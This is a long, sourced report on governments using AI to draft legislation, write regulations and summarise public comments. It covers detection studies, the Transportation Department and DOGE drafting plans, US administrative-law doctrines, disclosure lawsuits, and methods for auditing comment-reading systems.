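The United Arab Emirates has a far more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to link the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. The government predicted that the system would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The announcement named no AI model and no method for measuring the time saved, so outsiders have had little basis for judging the programme. Fewer people can also catch mistakes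 publicly, because the country's half-elected national council only advises on legislation.

### AI text in parliamentary documents

Rosário disclosed that he used a chatbot, but most politicians who use one probably don't. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) looked for undisclosed AI writing in UK written statements and Swedish motions, neither of which are laws. Ministers mostly use written statements to put government business on the record, and members of the Swedish parliament use motions to make proposals.

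To train a detector, the researchers selected 1,400 texts in each language from 2014 to 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite summarised each text. A model then wrote a full text from the summary in a new session, much as a politician might start from a few key points. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions and half the British ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the rest. Training gave each word and pair of words a weight, which was positive if it was more common in the AI versions. The detector flags a text if the weights add up to zero or more.

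On paragraphs outside its training data, the detector was right 95% of the time in English and 97% in Swedish. The researchers then ran it on newer documents, first on each whole document and then on each paragraph separately.

| UK year | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged | Swedish session | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% | | | |
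| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The 2021 flags in the first row are presumably all false positives, because ChatGPT had not been released. The rate rose by half in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of November. That increase amounts to perhaps nine statements and could be chance, but it could also mean that official vocabulary was drifting away from the detector's training texts. If false positives stayed at the 2021 or 2022 rate, about 12% or 13% of the 2026 statements would contain a paragraph of AI text.

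The Swedish whole-text figures are the strongest evidence. Probably more than a hundred motions were flagged in the latest session, against one in 2021–22, and gradual changes in vocabulary are unlikely to explain a rise that large. The equivalent British rise to 2.1% comes from roughly half a dozen statements. The Swedish rate could also be too low, because the detector was trained only on Gemini's Swedish and may miss text from other models. The rate excludes motions under 2,000 characters. As with public comments, a flag can't show whether a model wrote the text or heavily edited it.

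The US Congress shows a similar trend. For *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, Gillham (2026) ran 21,388 floor remarks through a detector made by his company, Originality.ai. It flagged 8.4% of remarks as likely AI in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026 up to mid-August. These percentages are uncertain because the analysis included no speeches from before ChatGPT, which would have shown how often the detector wrongly flags congressional rhetoric. The differences between members are more informative. Of the 270 members with at least ten remarks in 2026, 80 had none flagged and 25 had more than 40% flagged. Personal speaking styles could explain some of this variation, but heavy chatbot use in some offices would produce the same pattern.

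### Rules on disclosure

Suvanto and colleagues searched the British and Swedish documents for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model" and found no admission of AI use. Gillham found no senator or representative who said AI had drafted a remark.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a global association of parliaments, advises them to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version. Under a British framework, government employees should label AI-generated content where possible. Suvanto and colleagues call the silence an "egregious violation" of such guidelines, a strong charge given that they acknowledge none is binding.

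American legislatures have focused on which AI tools their staff may use. The House announced an AI policy in September 2024. Schuman (2026) cited it in testimony asking for a full-time post to help coordinate Congress's data and technology projects. State of the Art, a newsletter on technology in government, reports that a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that the share of state legislative staff using AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, while the number of legislatures with a formal policy stayed flat. McQue reports that no US regulation requires a human to draft legislative text.

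### The House drafting office

In the House, the Office of the Legislative Counsel normally turns members' ideas into bills. One person who has advised the office on AI told Politico that its lawyers spend more time fixing AI-drafted bills than they would need to write them from scratch. Four congressional staff members involved in drafting said AI use was becoming routine.

The claim about time comes from one anonymous adviser, and nobody has published measurements that would test it. The office's workload figures don't yet show a large, sustained increase. Requests in the first 60 days of the current Congress, which began in January 2025, were 72% higher than in the same period of the previous one, but over the first 13 months they were only 5.7% higher (23,239, up from 21,979).

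A count of requests would not show the extra work if each one took longer. Warren Burke, the head of the office, wrote in March 2026 that text drafted outside the office, whether by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. He said the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". The office has little spare capacity. In the 2023–24 Congress its lawyers prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced. The number of attorneys has grown by 59% since the 2019–20 Congress, and 58% of the current 78 have less than ten years' service. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, asked for $18.4 million to run the office in the 2026 fiscal year.

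The mistakes officials described to Politico were small and easy to overlook. An AI-drafted bill might define "state" as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from a federal programme, or it might get a statutory reference wrong. Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, said AI has trouble telling whether money should take the form of a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant.

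Suppose a bill is meant to help the dairy farmer with the $1,800 a year that her well tests would cost. A tax credit would cut her tax bill by $1,800. A deduction would cut her taxable income by $1,800, which would save her $396 at a 22% tax rate. But farms can usually deduct business costs already, so a new deduction might give her nothing extra. If she made a loss and owed no tax, an ordinary credit would be worthless to her that year, but a grant would still pay her $1,800. A sponsor who asks a chatbot for "tax relief for well testing" has not specified which of these the bill should provide, so that will depend on what the chatbot drafts.

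### One word in a definition

The farmer's bill also has to define a small dairy farm. One draft might cover any dairy farm that "keeps fewer than 100 cows", and another any that "milks fewer than 100 cows". A dairy cow gives no milk for about two months before she calves, so part of every herd is usually dry, and the second draft could cover a farm that keeps more than 100 cows.

| Farm | "Keeps fewer than 100 cows" | "Milks fewer than 100 cows" |
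|---|---|---|
| 80 cows, 68 in milk | Covered | Covered |
| 110 cows, 93 in milk | Not covered | Covered |
| 130 cows, 110 in milk | Not covered | Not covered |
| 98 cows in winter and 104 in June, never more than 90 in milk | Depends on the date | Covered |

The better wording depends on the bill's purpose. If small farms get special treatment because they earn less, the number of cows in milk is a fair guide to income. If the concern is manure seeping into wells, dry cows should be counted too. The first wording also needs a date or an average, or the fourth farm will move in and out of the law during the year. An experienced drafter would call the sponsor's office and ask about the purpose. A staff member who requests a finished bill from a model could get the same question back, but will usually get a bill with the wording already chosen.

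Other errors appear only when someone reads the clause beside existing law. The bill might borrow its definition of "well" from section 4(b) of the state water code, but the legislature renumbered the code last year and 4(b) now defines a septic tank. Or the code might already require quarterly tests "notwithstanding any other law", leaving a judge to decide whether the new monthly duty has any effect. A model that drafts from memory can also cite a section that never existed. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the House office, said wrong references were a guaranteed way to put "thousands of bugs into our legal system".

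Software can catch many of these errors. The House office already uses the Comparative Print Suite, a program that shows how a bill would change the text of the US Code. When the program can't reliably place a change, it returns an error. A drafting model with access to the current code and a checker of this kind should make far fewer citation errors than a chatbot working alone, but the checker can't determine what the sponsor wants the bill to accomplish.

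### The Transportation Department's plan

Federal agencies write far more binding text than Congress does, and at least one has planned to have an AI model do most of the writing. Citing internal records and interviews with six staff members, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation intended to draft regulations with its version of Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover matters such as aircraft safety, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals.

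More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and staff would do the rest. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later told colleagues that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, in 30 days, a process that can now take months or years.

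The officials' main reason was speed. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," Zerzan said, according to meeting notes. "We want good enough." He added that the department was "flooding the zone". The presenter reportedly called most of a rule's preamble, which explains the agency's reasons, "word salad" that Gemini could produce.

During the demonstration, Gemini turned a topic from the audience into what looked like a proposed rule. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part people have to obey. In many rules, the preamble is much longer than that text, so a tool could write 80% to 90% of the words and leave nearly all the difficult drafting undone. The preamble also matters, because a court will look there for the agency's reasons.

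Staff objected that rule-writing takes knowledge of the subject and of existing statutes, regulations and case law, and that mistakes could injure or kill people. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys, so fewer people remained to check the drafts.

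Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, went further than the evidence in arguing that the department would let models decide and leave people to monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". A cybersecurity official at one of the department's agencies used that phrase at a separate event, while speaking about AI adoption in general. The reported plan still had staff reviewing Gemini's drafts. Ascher's argument that proofreading is not enough is stronger, because an official who corrects the wording of a rule may never ask whether its reasoning holds.

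### What has come of it

The department had already used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule, according to a staff member briefed on it. The rule was still unpublished in January 2026, and ProPublica did not name it, so outsiders can't compare the draft with any version the agency issues. Skerry writes in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* that the department announced its plan, but the plan became public through leaked notes and interviews, and the department did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

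Zerzan had called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort. Four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no plan to use AI in rulemaking at other agencies, and one thought the claim was "very much a marketing thing". *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that by August 2026 several agencies were using or testing AI in rulemaking, mainly to manage public comments.

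Published documents have provided little evidence so far. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran the Pangram detector on about 3,000 documents from ten US and Chinese government sources. They found no sign of AI writing in 386 Federal Register documents that mentioned AI, 86 of them from the first four months of 2026. A sample limited to documents that mention AI would miss most transport rules, and 86 recent documents are too few to rule out occasional use. China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, had the highest score of the ten sources. Pangram flagged an average of 13% of the text in the regulator's 2026 documents, up from almost none in 2021, though independent evidence of the detector's accuracy in Chinese is limited. Pangram helped fund the study.

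### Software for cutting rules

Other federal tools are meant to remove regulations. This also involves legal drafting, because an agency usually has to propose a repeal and justify it. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led. The presentation proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. The program would automatically draft the documents "for attorneys to edit".

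One such tool is SweetREX, which runs mainly on Gemini and is named after its creator, an economics undergraduate. DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations, according to *FAR from the APA*, a Notice & Comment article by a policy director and an intern at an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation. The article also repeats a report that the tool wrote all of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's deregulations, but it does not list the rules involved.

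Staff who disagreed with a SweetREX recommendation had to justify themselves in writing, which made it easier to accept a mistake than to correct one. A housing department employee told the Washington Post that the tool had wrongly marked some regulations as going beyond the statute because it had misread the text.

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* notes that the Treasury has also reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the paperwork. Such drafts are as hard to check as comment summaries. A lawyer can confirm that a draft fits one court decision, but confirming that it fits every relevant decision would mean researching the question again. A draft produced in 20 minutes therefore saves little time if a safety engineer and a lawyer then need weeks to verify it, and an agency that skips the verification has left out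 part of the job.

### Known errors and missing tests

Nobody has documented a case in which an AI drafting error in an enacted statute changed someone's rights. The confirmed mistakes are in other policy and legislative documents. In 2024 Alaska's education commissioner used AI while drafting a proposed state policy on phones in schools, and the Alaska Beacon found that four of the draft's six citations were to nonexistent studies. The commissioner said she had sent the state board corrected citations, but the version the board voted on still contained some of the errors. Gillham mentions an investigation in New Brunswick, Canada, that found what appeared to be drafting instructions in text read aloud in the legislature.

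In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna drew criticism over an amendment summary that her office had generated with Claude. She said that AI had not written the amendment itself and that most congressional staff use AI. A bad summary can still mislead members who vote without reading the full text.

There are few good tests of how well AI drafts legislation. Suvanto and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas that set benchmarks for AI-generated parliamentary text and tested whether further training improved it. But that study covered speeches, which can be fluent and persuasive without settling details that a law must define, such as which farms count as small. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told Politico that AI is "not capable of drafting legislation that you would want to enact". He was giving an expert judgment rather than a test result,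 and it may soon be outdated as models improve.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to McQue that trained people and models could each look for errors in the same draft legislation. A test of drafting could work like the table of farms. Experienced drafters would write instructions for, say, 50 short bills, and list cases for each with the sponsor's answer on who should be covered. Models, junior lawyers and lawyers working with models would draft from the same instructions. Reviewers who did not know who wrote each draft would apply it to the cases, count the wrong answers and check every citation. They would also record how long the legislative counsel took to make each draft ready to introduce, which would show whether repairing AI drafts takes longer than starting afresh.

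### Who gains from cheaper drafting

The best case for AI drafting comes from legislators who have almost no help. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, told McQue that members in Vermont and many other states have no offices or paid staff. She said she uses language models to summarise bills, compare other states' laws and suggest revisions. One such search led her to a California law on data held by the state. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and introduced a bill based on that law.

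Congress has a milder version of the same shortage. Noveck (2025) testified that its committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980, and that its research, audit and budget offices have shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. The Committee on House Administration (2024) argued that AI could help Congress match the capabilities of the much larger executive branch. But Karen Donfried, the head of Congress's research service, told a hearing in June 2026 that she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models" to produce analysis for members and urged them to ask her staff first, according to the committee's summary.

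AI drafting also helps people who already have influence. Priestley worries that a lobbyist could hand a committee chair an amendment written by AI, and that it could pass without any lawyer reading it, though she knows of no case. Lobbyists supplied draft language long before AI, but a group that once had to pay a lawyer can now produce ten versions in an afternoon. Someone who knows the subject well enough to specify "milks" instead of "keeps" will get more from the tool than a member who asks for a bill about small farms and can't tell the difference.

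AI companies could in principle shape the drafts as well, including drafts of the laws that govern them. The experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that users might not notice. However, Priestley was surprised that models gave her evidence against AI when she asked about its dangers. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, raised the less sinister problem that models trained on existing laws may steer legislators towards what others have already done.

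Inside an agency, the person who writes the prompt has the most control. Ben Zipperer, an economist quoted by Newhouse, pointed out that a company that replaced its staff with bad AI would lose customers, while politics is the only such check on an agency. In July 2025, Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered state agencies to use software from the start-up Vulcan Technologies as part of an effort to cut regulation by a third. Similar software could search for gaps in the rules that leave people unprotected, but only if someone in charge asked for that.

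House members and interest groups can write bills with any chatbot they like, but the lawyers who have to repair those bills can't use commercial AI for the work, according to Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite. The House's drafting office has set up a group of staff to evaluate Microsoft's Copilot for tasks such as legal research.

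## What does the law require when AI reads comments or writes rules?

The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't mention AI. A court would apply the same tests to a rule made with a language model as to any other rule. Using the model probably doesn't by itself make a rule fail those tests, but a mistake the model causes can. It is less clear how a court would treat a final rule that looked well reasoned if no official had thought about the comments.

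Former federal officials warned in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that courts might overturn rules made with AI's help. No court is known to have decided such a case. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, calls the arguments against approving a model's work without real scrutiny reasonable but "untested".

### Four legal doctrines

Under *State Farm*, an agency's reasoning fails if it ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts the evidence, or relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, point out that the typical errors of language models fall into these categories. A summary that leaves out the frozen wells ignores part of the problem, and an invented study leaves the agency's conclusion without evidence. The agency's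 reasoning would fail the test in both cases, whether a language model or an employee made the error.

The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) argues that judges may be unable to tell whether a decision made with an AI model was reasonable, because nobody can fully trace how the model reaches its output. That is a serious problem if the agency's only reason for monthly well tests is that a model recommended them. It matters much less if officials give reasons that a judge can check against the evidence, because judges can't trace an official's thinking either.

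The duty to answer significant comments also depends on the result, so an agency that fails to answer one breaches the duty whether a model or an employee lost the comment. But the Act says that an agency makes its rule "after consideration of the relevant matter presented". If "consideration" means thought by a human being, leaving it entirely to a model could be unlawful even when every reply is accurate.

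Courts review a rule on the administrative record, so they don't accept better reasons that the agency's lawyers think of later. An agency can use AI and still meet the requirement to produce a complete record, but not if it leaves out material that informed the decision.

The fourth doctrine favours the agency. Courts presume that officials did their jobs properly, which includes considering the material before them. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how thoroughly he had studied the record. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), it said that a challenger needs strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour to question officials about their reasoning when the agency has made formal findings. Officials have long relied on staff summaries, so proof that they used a model is unlikely to overcome the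 presumption, though proof that nobody considered the comments might.

### When the agency never answers

Suppose the agriculture department is a federal agency, and the northern farmer sues because the department's model left the ice out of its summary and the final rule never mentions frozen wells.

She must first show that the rule harms her, which is easy because she will violate it every January. She must also show that she or another commenter raised the point clearly enough for the department to notice. A sentence saying that nobody can draw a sample from December to February should be enough. Then she must show that the comment was significant and that nothing in the final rule answers it. Agencies may answer similar comments together, so the department's lawyers will look for a passage that might cover the ice, but a reply about laboratory fees would not be enough.

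The Act also requires courts to consider whether an error did any harm. The missing reply would have been harmless if the department had already exempted frozen wells for another reason, but here a reply could have changed the rule. The department can't now defend the rule by telling the judge that farmers could thaw their wellheads, because it didn't give that reason when it adopted the rule. If she wins, the court will send the rule back to the department, and courts often cancel the rule as well. The department could then adopt monthly tests again with a proper answer about the ice.

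The farmer never needs to prove that the department used AI. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel expect most cases to go this way. They argue that a court will strike down a rule that ignores a major concern, regardless of how the agency wrote it, and will seldom ask about AI if the rule is sound on its face. However, they add that a judge who already doubts the agency's reasons may doubt them more on learning that a model helped write them.

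| What happened to the letter | What the final rule says about ice | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| A model left it out of the summary | Nothing | Farmer |
| An employee misfiled it | Nothing | Farmer |
| A model drafted a reply, and an official checked it against the letter | A sound answer | Department |
| A model drafted a reply, and no official thought about the letter | A sound answer | Probably the department, unless she can prove what happened |

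### A good answer that nobody thought about

In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida worries about the case in the last row of the table. When Congress passed the Act in 1946, somebody had to read a comment and think about it to write a decent reply, so a written reply was fair evidence of thought. It no longer is, because reading and writing take much less effort with language models.

Aida describes a hypothetical case in which the housing department repeals a regulation using a model to draft the proposal, analyse the comments and write the replies, while a person looks over each draft. The public might get more detailed replies than before, even though nobody at the department had read the best comments in full. Officials would also lose the chance to change their minds while trying to write a defence of the rule.

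Jones and Ünel doubt that so much would be lost. They argue that agencies do most of their thinking before they publish a proposal, and already hire contractors to read and summarise the comments. Companies and interest groups often comment mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit. Still, Spangher and colleagues found that agencies agreed with about a quarter of the comments they answered, which suggests that officials don't read them purely for show. Aida's argument is a persuasive warning about the quality of rules, but it would be harder to win a lawsuit with it.

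The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, has said that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. Relying on a one-sided AI summary could also breach that duty. But the court objected to the skew, so an official who relied on an accurate AI summary would probably not breach the duty. Ascher and Lewis write that the limits of this rule are far from clear.

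Ascher and Lewis also suggest that a model can make an agency's mind impossible to change. A court can disqualify an official who has an "unalterably closed mind", although they know of no challenger who has proved it. A model told to reject every criticism might never pass a good point on to anyone. But the doctrine concerns the official's mind, and an official can be open to persuasion while using a bad tool. Such a prompt would be more useful as evidence of what the official intended, because it may survive in a file, unlike a spoken order to a junior employee.

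An agency's own timetable could also be evidence of whether anyone considered the comments. According to Ascher and Lewis, DOGE's plan for cutting regulations allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written proposal and 0.01 seconds for each comment. At that rate, an official would get through the 4,000 letters about wells in 40 seconds, and a court would find it hard to presume that someone had considered them.

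### Do prompts and outputs belong in the record?

The closest ruling so far is about cancelled grants. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), a federal trial judge in New York held that the government acted unlawfully when it ended more than 1,400 grants to scholars and cultural organisations in April 2025. A DOGE employee had pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The agency's acting chairman, whose name appeared on the termination letters, did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT.

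The government first gave the court 27 documents as the administrative record, which did not mention AI or show how anyone had chosen the grants. The court held that the record must include everything the decision-makers had "directly or indirectly considered" and ordered the government to produce the rest. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the ChatGPT material.

Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, reports that the government also tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers. The court replied that they were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Ascher reasonably concludes that an agency can't blame its tools. But the article exaggerates in calling ChatGPT's answers the basis for all the terminations, because DOGE combined them with staff ratings and keyword searches. The judge based the decision on free speech,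 equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority, and did not hold that using AI is arbitrary. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

The farmer could still use what the judge said about the record. If officials read the model's summary instead of the letters, they directly considered the summary. The prompt determined what the summary contained, so she could argue that they indirectly considered the prompt.

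The department would have good replies. Courts normally presume that the record an agency submits is complete. The D.C. Circuit held in 2019 that documents showing an agency's internal deliberations are not part of the record unless there is evidence of bad faith, and a staff memo summarising comments may well count as such a document. The grant case was also extreme, because the first record contained almost no explanation. A rule comes with a long public statement of reasons and a docket of comments, so a judge may feel able to review it without seeing the prompts.

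If the department gave a sound answer without considering the farmer's letter, she needs the prompts and logs to prove it, but a court may not order the department to hand them over until she has evidence of misconduct. If the department never used her letter and gave no answer, she can win with the public docket alone.

The agency may not have the material either. Private contractors design many of the government's AI systems, and the Center for Progressive Reform warns that fast commercial purchasing can conflict with the openness that rulemaking requires. If a vendor builds hidden prompts into its product and the contract doesn't give the agency access to them, officials can't put those prompts in the record.

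### Should agencies use AI for this at all?

Public Citizen thinks agencies shouldn't use AI to write regulations. Skerry argues on its behalf that a model only predicts which words go together, while a regulation needs scientific rigour and the judgment of experienced staff. Because the government is already using AI, the group also recommends safeguards to reduce the harm. Its comparison with predictive text on a phone is a poor guide to what current models can do, and how a model produces text doesn't show how often it makes mistakes. Skerry makes a stronger point in warning that confident prose can lead staff to trust a wrong answer. But that supports strict checking more than a ban, at least for tasks where staff can check the work.

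John Nay and Troy Paredes make the opposite case in a 2025 law review article, *How Regulators Can Use AI*, which Skerry cites for the claim that AI can make regulators more effective, efficient and focused. Nay founded Norm Ai, which sells AI for regulatory compliance, so he has an interest in the answer. Paredes, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, spoke at a conference that Norm Ai co-hosted, described in the George Washington Regulatory Studies Center's *Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Their position has some legal support, because an agency that uses a model to look for arguments its staff missed is less likely to leave a significant comment unanswered. Whether this also saves time depends on how long it takes to check the model's output.

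*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher's April 2026 essay for the Harvard Journal on Legislation, takes a position between these two. It proposes that agencies treat a model like a capable junior employee whose work always needs review. Managers should see the prompts along with the output, and an agency should generate no more text than its staff have time to check. It presents these practices as good management, and explicitly not as rules a court could enforce.

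The comparison with junior staff is helpful but incomplete, because a manager can ask an employee next month why she left out the ice, and she may have raised it herself before then. The essay also recommends asking a model the same question several times and being more confident if the answers agree. This works for random errors, but not if the model overlooks the ice every time because the prompt asks only about cost.

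### Asking an agency what it did

In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher urges people to use their comments to ask agencies whether they used AI, because people can't challenge a use they don't know about. When the federal personnel office proposed changing the job protections of some career officials, Governing for Impact asked whether the office had used AI and, if so, which product and prompts it had used, what the output was, and how staff had checked and used it.

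Ascher relies on agencies' existing duties to disclose the critical facts behind a proposal and to explain the assumptions and methods of any computer model they use. Courts developed the second duty for models that supply evidence, such as forecasts of air pollution. It would apply naturally if a language model estimated how many wells are contaminated, or if the department cited a model's count of supporters as a reason for the rule. A tool that only sorts letters does work more like a filing clerk's, which agencies don't normally have to explain. Ascher accepts that the duties may not cover every use of AI.

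Ascher also thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to a comment that makes legal and policy arguments for disclosure. That duty is doubtful when a comment asks only a general question about AI, because the answer would rarely change the rule and the comment might not count as significant. An agency is more likely to owe a reply to a commenter who asks whether a model produced a particular figure in the proposal. Agencies mostly use AI to read comments after the deadline for submitting them, which makes it hard to raise that use in a comment.

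A clear disclosure rule would avoid these difficulties. Aida wants agencies to say when they use AI in notice and comment, and perhaps to publish their prompts and models. Jones and Ünel would also let the public comment on which model an agency chooses and how it plans to limit the model's risks. Publishing an exact prompt in advance could help someone write a comment that manipulates the model, but the agency could release the prompt with the final rule instead.

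### The Education Department lawsuits

The public can also use freedom-of-information law to ask about agencies' use of AI, though this has revealed little so far. Student Defense, a legal group that represents students, sued the Education Department on October 2, 2025. Its press release said the suit followed the department's "alleged use" of AI to review and answer comments (Student Defense, 2025). Skerry later wrote that the department "appeared to have utilized AI" for this.

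The complaint itself, Student Defense's *National Student Legal Defense Network v. U.S. Department of Education* (2025), claims much less. It mentions reports that agencies "may use" AI in this way and cites general articles on the subject. It offers no evidence that the Education Department did so, and it doesn't seek to overturn any rule. In July 2025 the group requested contracts, policies, emails, training materials and technical descriptions. The department acknowledged this and said in August that it had sent the request to the relevant offices for a search. Student Defense heard nothing more and sued over the failure to search for the records and release them.

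An earlier suit, from September 2025, sought similar records about changes to a programme that forgives public servants' student loans, according to Student Defense's *Oversight of the use of AI in Federal Rulemaking*. That page links to both complaints but not to a reply from the department or a ruling. A separate case challenges the loan forgiveness rule directly. The nonprofits that sued argue that the rule is contrary to law, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Robert F. Kennedy Center for Justice and Human Rights v. McMahon*. They can make that argument without knowing whether a person or an AI read the comments.

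On June 4, 2026, the group sued again. Student Defense (2026) reported that the department had not answered two February requests about AI in rulemaking, although the law normally requires a response within 20 business days. The department may have broken that law, but its failure to respond isn't evidence that it used AI on comments.

### Federal inventories and British records

The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires federal agencies to keep public inventories of their current and planned AI uses. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to adopt AI faster, appoint a chief AI officer and update their inventories every year.

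The memorandum also sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning a system whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to important services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep it under human oversight. An agency can argue that a comment-sorting tool is not high-impact, but that argument is weaker if officials see only what the tool shows them.

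An inventory entry describes a tool in general and doesn't have to list the dockets an agency used it on. The farmer might learn that the agriculture department owns a comment-sorting model but not that it sorted her letter. Neither the Act nor the memorandum requires an agency to mention AI in a final rule. An outsider would also have trouble enforcing the memorandum in court because it is an instruction from one part of the executive branch to others.

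The UK requires more detail about fewer tools. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. The record explains who is responsible for the tool, how it works, what data it uses, what risks it carries and what role people have in the decision. This requirement is government policy, not statute, and has exemptions. A record describes the tool in general, so it need not include the prompts or results from any one consultation.

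In Britain, a public body that consults people must take their responses into account "conscientiously", a standard the UK Supreme Court endorsed in *Moseley v. Haringey* (2014). Ministers may rely on summaries by officials, so a summary from Consult or CAT is probably acceptable if it is accurate. As in the United States, someone whose argument was left out would find it easier to prove the omission than to prove a lack of thought.

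## How can these systems be audited?

An auditor can test a comment-reading system by giving it a docket whose contents are partly known and comparing the output with those known contents. Governments have done parts of such an audit on tools already in use, mostly by having staff check theme labels. No agency appears to have published a test of whether its tool keeps rare arguments, or whether it treats a comment differently depending on who signed it.

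General guidance on evaluating AI covers only part of how to design an audit. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency that was open for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices for evaluating AI as "only beginning to emerge". The most useful advice for outside evaluators is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do. An audit of a public comment system also needs deliberate attacks and tests of how the model tends to behave, which the document leaves out.

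### An invented docket

Suppose the plan for monthly well tests has received 10,000 comments. The agriculture department's tool labels each comment with a stance and one or more themes, then writes a summary of 3,000 sentences, each linked to the comments it is based on. The auditor receives the comments, the labels, the summary and a private copy of the system.

The auditor submits test comments only to a private copy of the docket. Filing them in the real docket would put false evidence in the record and could break the law against false statements to a federal agency. The auditor also writes down what will count as failure before running the tests, because almost any result can be explained away afterwards.

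### Tracing sentences to their sources

To measure faithfulness, the auditor draws 300 of the 3,000 sentences at random, and two people separately check each one against the linked comments. A sentence fails if it contains a claim that appears in no comment, credits a claim to the wrong commenter, or changes a claim's strength, for instance by turning "some wells" into "most wells".

Suppose all 300 sampled sentences pass. If a share *p* of all the sentences were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1%. The auditor can then be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the sentences are wrong, though this summary could still contain about 30 wrong sentences. One error in the sample would raise the limit to 1.6%, and two would raise it to 2.1%, so a department that wants to stay under 2% has to reject the summary if the sample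 contains two or more errors.

Some sentences have no single source. To check "62% of commenters opposed the rule", the auditor needs a random sample of comments and people to label each comment's stance. A sample of 300 would estimate the true share to within about five and a half percentage points.

*Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), an outside study of how the EPA responds to comments, shows why people should do the checking. It used a language model to decide which comments addressed which legal obligations in a rule, and two annotators then labelled 100 of the comment-obligation pairs blind. On whether a comment addressed the obligation, chance-corrected agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 was 1.00 between the annotators and 0.82 between the annotators and the model. On stance, the figures were 0.95 and about 0.70. The model did well but was clearly less reliable than the annotators. The study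 also checked 66 of the obligations the model extracted and found 95% of them correct, though with so few checks the true figure could be as low as 88%.

This test can't find an argument missing from the summary, no matter how many sentences the auditor traces, because every sentence could be accurate even if none of them mentions ice.

### Planting rare arguments

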